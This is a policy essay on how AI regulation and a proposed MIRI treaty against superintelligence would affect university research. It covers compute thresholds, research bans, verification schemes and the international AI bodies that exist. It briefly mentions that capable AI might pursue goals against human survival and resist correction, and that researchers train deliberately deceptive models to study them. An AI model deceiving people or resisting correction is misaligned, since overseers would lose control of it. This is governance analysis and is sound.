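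It is less clear how the Act applies when a university shares what it has built. A free release can count as putting a model on the market if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. A doctoral student who posts a model for other scientists is probably not engaged in commercial activity. It is less clear whether a release is commercial if a company paid for the model and plans to sell services based on it.

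In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train the most powerful models. It exempted accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they were doing academic research. If a developer transferred all its rights in a model, the new owner would take over the legal duties, so a company couldn't avoid them by buying a model from a university. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to revise it, partly by replacing the spending test with one based on revenue.

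China has a comparable exemption. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services do not apply to universities and other organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China, but Chinese universities also face ethics review.

Supporters of these exemptions can point out that universities produce few powerful models. A company with thousands of employees can write safety plans and incident reports, but a professor with four students would have to stop doing research to do the paperwork. Universities also check companies' claims. Researchers who study deception in AI sometimes deliberately train a model to deceive, and a law that treated every such model as a product would hinder their search for faults in AI systems. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects scientific research from constraint.

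Critics can answer that a model's danger doesn't depend on who trained it. A university that publishes a model openly gives up more control over it than a company that keeps its model on its own servers and can block a user. An exemption might also attract work that a company would rather not do under its own name. The "sole purpose" wording in Europe and the "to the extent" wording in New York limit this, but a regulator would have to read the contracts to apply them. Nuclear authorities similarly read grant proposals to tell basic research from reactor design.

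Removing the academic exemptions would change little at present. No university comes near the thresholds in New York's RAISE Act, and the flu model would probably fall outside both laws anyway. It needs too little computing power for the RAISE Act, and it is neither a general-purpose model nor designed for a use, such as hiring or policing, that the EU Act classes as high-risk. A law meant to cover it would have to target dangerous biological capabilities, regardless of who built the model.

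The exemptions could matter more as universities gain access to larger computers. New York is itself helping to fund Empire AI, a shared computing centre in Buffalo for the state's universities, which has a planned budget of more than $400 million. If such a centre trained a model as capable as a leading company's, a blanket academic exemption would be hard to justify. A threshold based on a model's abilities, or on the computing power used to train it, would spare small research groups without exempting a large project just because a university runs it.

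## A proposed treaty that would restrict AI research

AI laws in Europe and New York exempt most university research. A draft treaty published in November 2025 would let universities train small models without seeking permission, but it would ban some research into better training methods, however little computing power the work needs.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty by four writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. They offer the draft as an example for governments to adapt. No government backs it, and they concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

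### The case for a halt

The treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A modern model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, rather than from code written line by line. Nobody can reliably work out from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues argue that a system built this way and far more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and that people might not be able to correct the mistake.

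The case for the proposed treaty rests mainly on the need to act under uncertainty, rather than on a long proof that AI is dangerous. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and governments take strict precautions against much smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry. The 10% figure is a weak measurement because expert opinions vary widely and there are no past cases to check them against. It is better evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously.

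The halt could last for decades, until researchers had learned to make such systems safe. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that ran it day to day. Other countries could join the treaty, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members. Enforcement would start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would authorise cyber or military attacks on AI hardware in any country, whether or not it had joined the treaty.

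### Limits on training and computers

The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s, cautious estimate | Time on 16 H100s, the drafters' estimate |
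|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 18 days | Up to 7 days |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring | More than 18 days | More than 7 days |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, if it adds training to a model that predates the treaty | Banned | More than 6 months | More than 10 weeks |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years | More than 2 years |

The cautious estimate assumes that an H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and that training achieves 40% of the peak. Sixteen chips then perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and take 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10^22 operations. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, and achieves 50% of that peak. Developers do train models with 8-bit numbers, and the draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full one,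 so the shorter times are the better guide to what the rule permits. The shorter times also assume that the chips work on one project continuously, which rarely happens on a cluster that several research groups share.

To train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP, a university would have to submit all its training code and data in advance. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, even if the university were in a third country such as Brazil. They would allow only techniques on an approved list. Exceptions would be possible for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

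The hardware rule would affect more universities than the training rule. A third eight-chip H100 server in the same building would take a department over the limit. The limit also covers memory, so a department could own only one eight-chip server of Nvidia H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but more memory. Many research universities already own far more chips than the limit allows. In 2024, for example, Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s for academic AI research.

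Governments would have 120 days to bring all such clusters into monitored facilities, although the drafters' timetable gives the smallest until the second year. A large university data centre could stay where it is if it accepted inspectors. A smaller group might have to send its chips to a shared facility and use them remotely. It would still own the chips, but moving them would require 14 days' notice and approval.

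### Why the draft also restricts research

Better methods let developers build equally capable AI models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 16 chips today would take about five next year and less than one after three years, so a fixed limit on hardware would soon be too high. A single discovery can also exceed this trend, as when the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. The drafters also worry about kinds of AI that might need few chips from the start.

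A study by another MIRI researcher, who also worked on the draft, tested whether limits on computing would slow such discoveries. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models had used, and estimated the computing behind the original papers. About half would still have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Several of his examples came from universities:

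| Method | Purpose | University | FLOP in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into reusable fragments | Edinburgh | 9.0 × 10^18 |
| AdamW (2018) | Improves how training adjusts a model's numbers | Freiburg | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps values inside a model stable, at low cost | Edinburgh | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central calculation in transformers | Stanford | 6.2 × 10^20 |

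All four are far below the 10^22 threshold. Sixteen H100s could repeat the AdamW experiments in less than an hour. A treaty that limited only training runs and clusters would have allowed all of this work.

The study has several limits, most of which Barnett acknowledges. He counted only experiments that appeared in the papers, and researchers usually run many failed ones first. He left out methods that companies keep secret and everything done to a model after its main training. But researchers under a cap might have managed with less computing. He also counted every innovation equally, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. And the computing used for a typical innovation has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, and a cap would do more to slow research.

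### What the research rules would mean on a campus

Article VIII covers four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the computing it needs;
- methods for training models across many separate computers, outside monitored facilities;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

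Under the treaty, an international office would classify restricted AI research as either controlled, which could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Governments would have to stop prohibited research and could not support it by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" or helping people to collaborate on it. National laws would apply these rules to universities. The restrictions could affect computer scientists, electrical engineers who design chips, and materials scientists who study how to make them.

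Suppose a doctoral student working on one eight-chip server finds a way to train language models with half the usual computing. If the office classed the work as controlled, she could continue, but the office would see her results. If it classed the work as prohibited, her supervisor could no longer supervise it, her funder would have to withdraw and no journal in a member country could publish it. Because the discovery was accidental, she would report it through a secure channel that each government must set up. The draft doesn't settle what would then happen to her degree.

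It is also unclear whether a lecturer could still teach AdamW. The ban on teaching applies to prohibited research, but a published method might count as existing knowledge. The office would have to decide both this and whether a method that reduces computation by 20% does so "dramatically".

The draft encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, and would not restrict it. It would therefore allow a model that predicts dangerous flu mutations, but might ban a more efficient way to train chatbots. The treaty's purpose is to prevent superintelligence, and a specialised flu model is not a step towards it, so universities would still need their own reviews for other kinds of misuse.

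Under Article IX, each government would name an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and the home country could supervise the interviews. Officials could track whether people who used to do restricted work have changed jobs. American and Chinese auditors could work inside selected organisations, including those with projects that are hard to tell apart from banned research, and a large university AI department might qualify.

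Scher and colleagues suggest that this is feasible because the field's leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But the major academic AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and tens of millions may have some technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues also cite the IAEA's complementary access as a precedent for interviews, but chemical weapons inspections are a better one because inspectors have an explicit right to interview staff.

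Article X would protect people who report violations, and their families. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, offer asylum, and forbid retaliation, including dismissal and the cancellation of visas. These protections could matter to foreign doctoral students, who often depend on one professor for both their job and their right to stay.

A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But every member of the Executive Council would have to consent to each inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory, which no single country can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the draft, the two countries would monitor each other mainly through their own intelligence agencies. A university in a country without a council seat would not be protected by a veto.

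### Twenty-eight ways to check

In June 2026 the draft's lead author published a list of ways to check compliance, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher leaves open which research a treaty should ban. He considers three kinds of possible violator: governments with secret projects, established AI companies, and "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers". He expects the academics to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach to AI.

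| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for informants, interviews, search warrants |
| Organisations that declare themselves high-risk | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, review of papers before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods |
| Spread of dangerous AI | 3 | Securing models that could do AI research themselves |

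Five of the 28 measures are not verification in the usual sense. Educating researchers about the rules, for instance, makes accidental violations less likely but doesn't give other countries evidence of compliance.

Scher prefers informants and ordinary intelligence work for detecting secret projects, because both are well established. He suggests copying an American programme that pays 10% to 30% of the penalties to people who report financial fraud. He ranks lie detectors near the bottom because scientists have not established that they work for screening.

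For organisations that have declared themselves, he favours software that reads code and AI conversations and reports only possible violations, because a human auditor who read everything would learn a laboratory's unpublished ideas. The difficulty is proving to a foreign government that the software examined everything and that nobody fooled it. He also values checks on training runs, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale. A researcher would eventually need a big computer to find out whether a new method worked, and inspectors there could notice the method.

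These preferences rest on an informal weighing of benefits and drawbacks, and nobody has tried the mechanisms together. Scher describes the computing needed for half of Barnett's innovations as small enough to be effectively undetectable. He expects a legal ban alone to prevent much of the research, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. He estimates that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but acknowledges that this is speculative. He also expects AI systems to be doing much of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. Inspectors would then learn much less from watching a few thousand experts.

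Several of the treaty's mechanisms would be familiar to universities. A university might register research plans in advance, and at least five people from different departments might sign a statement that no banned work was under way. The plans would be hard to judge beforehand, as they are under the American rules on pathogen research. Review of papers before publication would be compulsory, unlike in the cryptographers' scheme of the 1980s, and AI research is hundreds of times larger than cryptography was then. Scher hopes that automation would keep review quick.

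### Verifying computing instead of research

Other proposals would monitor how computers are used without restricting ideas. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100 chips running for three months would perform about 10^25 operations, which is roughly a thousand times the level at which MIRI's draft starts monitoring and far more than most university projects use.

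The RAND paper describes six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on informants, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each layer should provide evidence on its own, so that a weakness in one does not ruin the whole system. The technical layers need years of development, but governments could start on the human ones sooner.

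The paper's limit on scale has a drawback, since small-scale use of a powerful model could still be dangerous. But the limit "could be seen as a feature" because it curbs government overreach.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), is less reassuring for universities. It assumes that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres, and that rapid progress in methods will make each chip more useful. Verification would then have to cover small data centres too. The report treats exempting weaker chips as a political choice, since an exemption would make a treaty easier to carry out but leave much AI work unregulated. Scher and Thiergart also concluded that governments might need to monitor fairly small data centres.

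The Oxford system would at least keep a university's data private. Suppose a country had promised not to train models on certain biological data. While a university there trained a model, special hardware would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that identifies the data and code without revealing them. The university would later send encrypted copies of both to a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected. A program there would confirm that the copies matched the commitment, check whether the university had followed the rule, and release only the result.

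Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate depends on a neutral data centre that can resist the best intelligence agencies, and they acknowledge that some of its security problems have no publicly known solution. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that verification tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets.

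This kind of check works on a computation because computations leave records. Proving that a piece of research never took place is much harder. Harack and colleagues warn that if a treaty had countries share their AI research, it might be impossible to know whether a country had also done secret research. The same problem applies to a ban. Harack and colleagues regard evidence from interviews and personnel as a useful supplement, but too unreliable to support a treaty alone.

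The choice between these proposals depends mostly on what a treaty is for. If governments want to test the largest models before release, they can monitor the largest computers and ignore a student with one server. If they want to prevent anyone from building AI above a certain level of ability for decades, any limit on computing will eventually fail as methods improve, and MIRI is right that they would have to restrict research as well. Because many ideas need testing at scale, a middle course may be possible. Inspectors could look for new methods on large computers while students remained free to publish and teach them. That would slow the use of new methods but not their discovery, and it would offer little protection against an approach that never needed a large computer.

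### Academic freedom and surveillance

Article VIII uses words such as "significantly" and "dramatically", and the head of the technical body could move the boundary of restricted research immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A university whose staff risked criminal penalties would probably drop doubtful projects long before anyone banned them. Scher and colleagues reply that researchers could ask the international office for a ruling. This would help an established professor more than a student with a deadline. Scher and colleagues also say that the restrictions should be as narrow as possible, though they accept that these may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

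The ban is meant to give scientists time to learn how to control advanced AI, but it could also hinder that research, because methods for controlling models often make them more useful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, is one reason chatbots follow instructions well. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and controlled research could continue under supervision. How well safety research fared would depend on how generously officials allowed such work.

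Other objections concern surveillance. The treaty would give governments lists of AI researchers, records of their employment and reasons to question them. Supervision by the home country would protect a researcher from foreign interviewers, but not from her own government if it wanted to silence her. Scher and colleagues accept that the system could serve authoritarian ends, and they propose multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that a race to superintelligence is a greater danger because it could give a handful of people unmatched power, but this argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely soon. Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the main risks of his mechanisms, and notes that protecting informants is much less open to abuse than most of the other mechanisms.

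A footnote in the draft treaty suggests that governments might consider extending crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at the expense of everyone else. The draft cites the Asilomar conference as a precedent for scientists accepting limits. But the biologists at Asilomar wrote their own rules and expected to relax them as they learned more, whereas two governments would set the rules for AI researchers.

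Constitutional law is another obstacle. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech. Rules on AI research would probably face the same challenge, and far more of the knowledge in that field is already public.

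### The international AI bodies that exist

No international body can inspect an AI laboratory. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, describes verification as a foundation of AI governance, but the ITU has no AI inspectors. Existing international AI bodies study, test or discuss AI, and academics have a larger part in them than they would under MIRI's draft treaty.

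The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel summarises research on AI's opportunities and risks, but it may not prescribe policy or cover military uses. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments can compare their approaches there, but the dialogue can't make binding decisions.

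Universities have the most influence through the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs. About 100 experts contribute to it, many of them professors, and some 30 governments nominate advisers. Like the UN panel, it relies on published evidence and whatever companies choose to disclose, and it has no power to require a company to share unpublished test results.

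Several governments have also founded institutes that test AI models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024. A year later it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests and compare methods. China, one of the two countries that MIRI's treaty would put in charge, is not a member. The institutes mostly test models that companies agree to share, and the network cannot compel access. Academics take part through jobs, secondments and grants. Britain's institute funds university research on AI safety, and Canada's supports academic projects through the research organisation CIFAR.

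The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It creates no inspectorate, and it exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with those values. It will usually not cover a university that trains an experimental model in its own laboratory.

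Academics have also discussed verification without waiting for governments. At a meeting in Venice in 2024, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, drew attention to the need for it. Harack and colleagues urge governments to protect such exchanges, and they list technical problems that universities could work on now, such as finding out whether the security features in existing chips can withstand attacks by a determined state. MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty in stages begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, exchanges of information and early research on verification. Restrictions on research would come only later, after the two governments had practised sharing information about their data centres and largest training runs.
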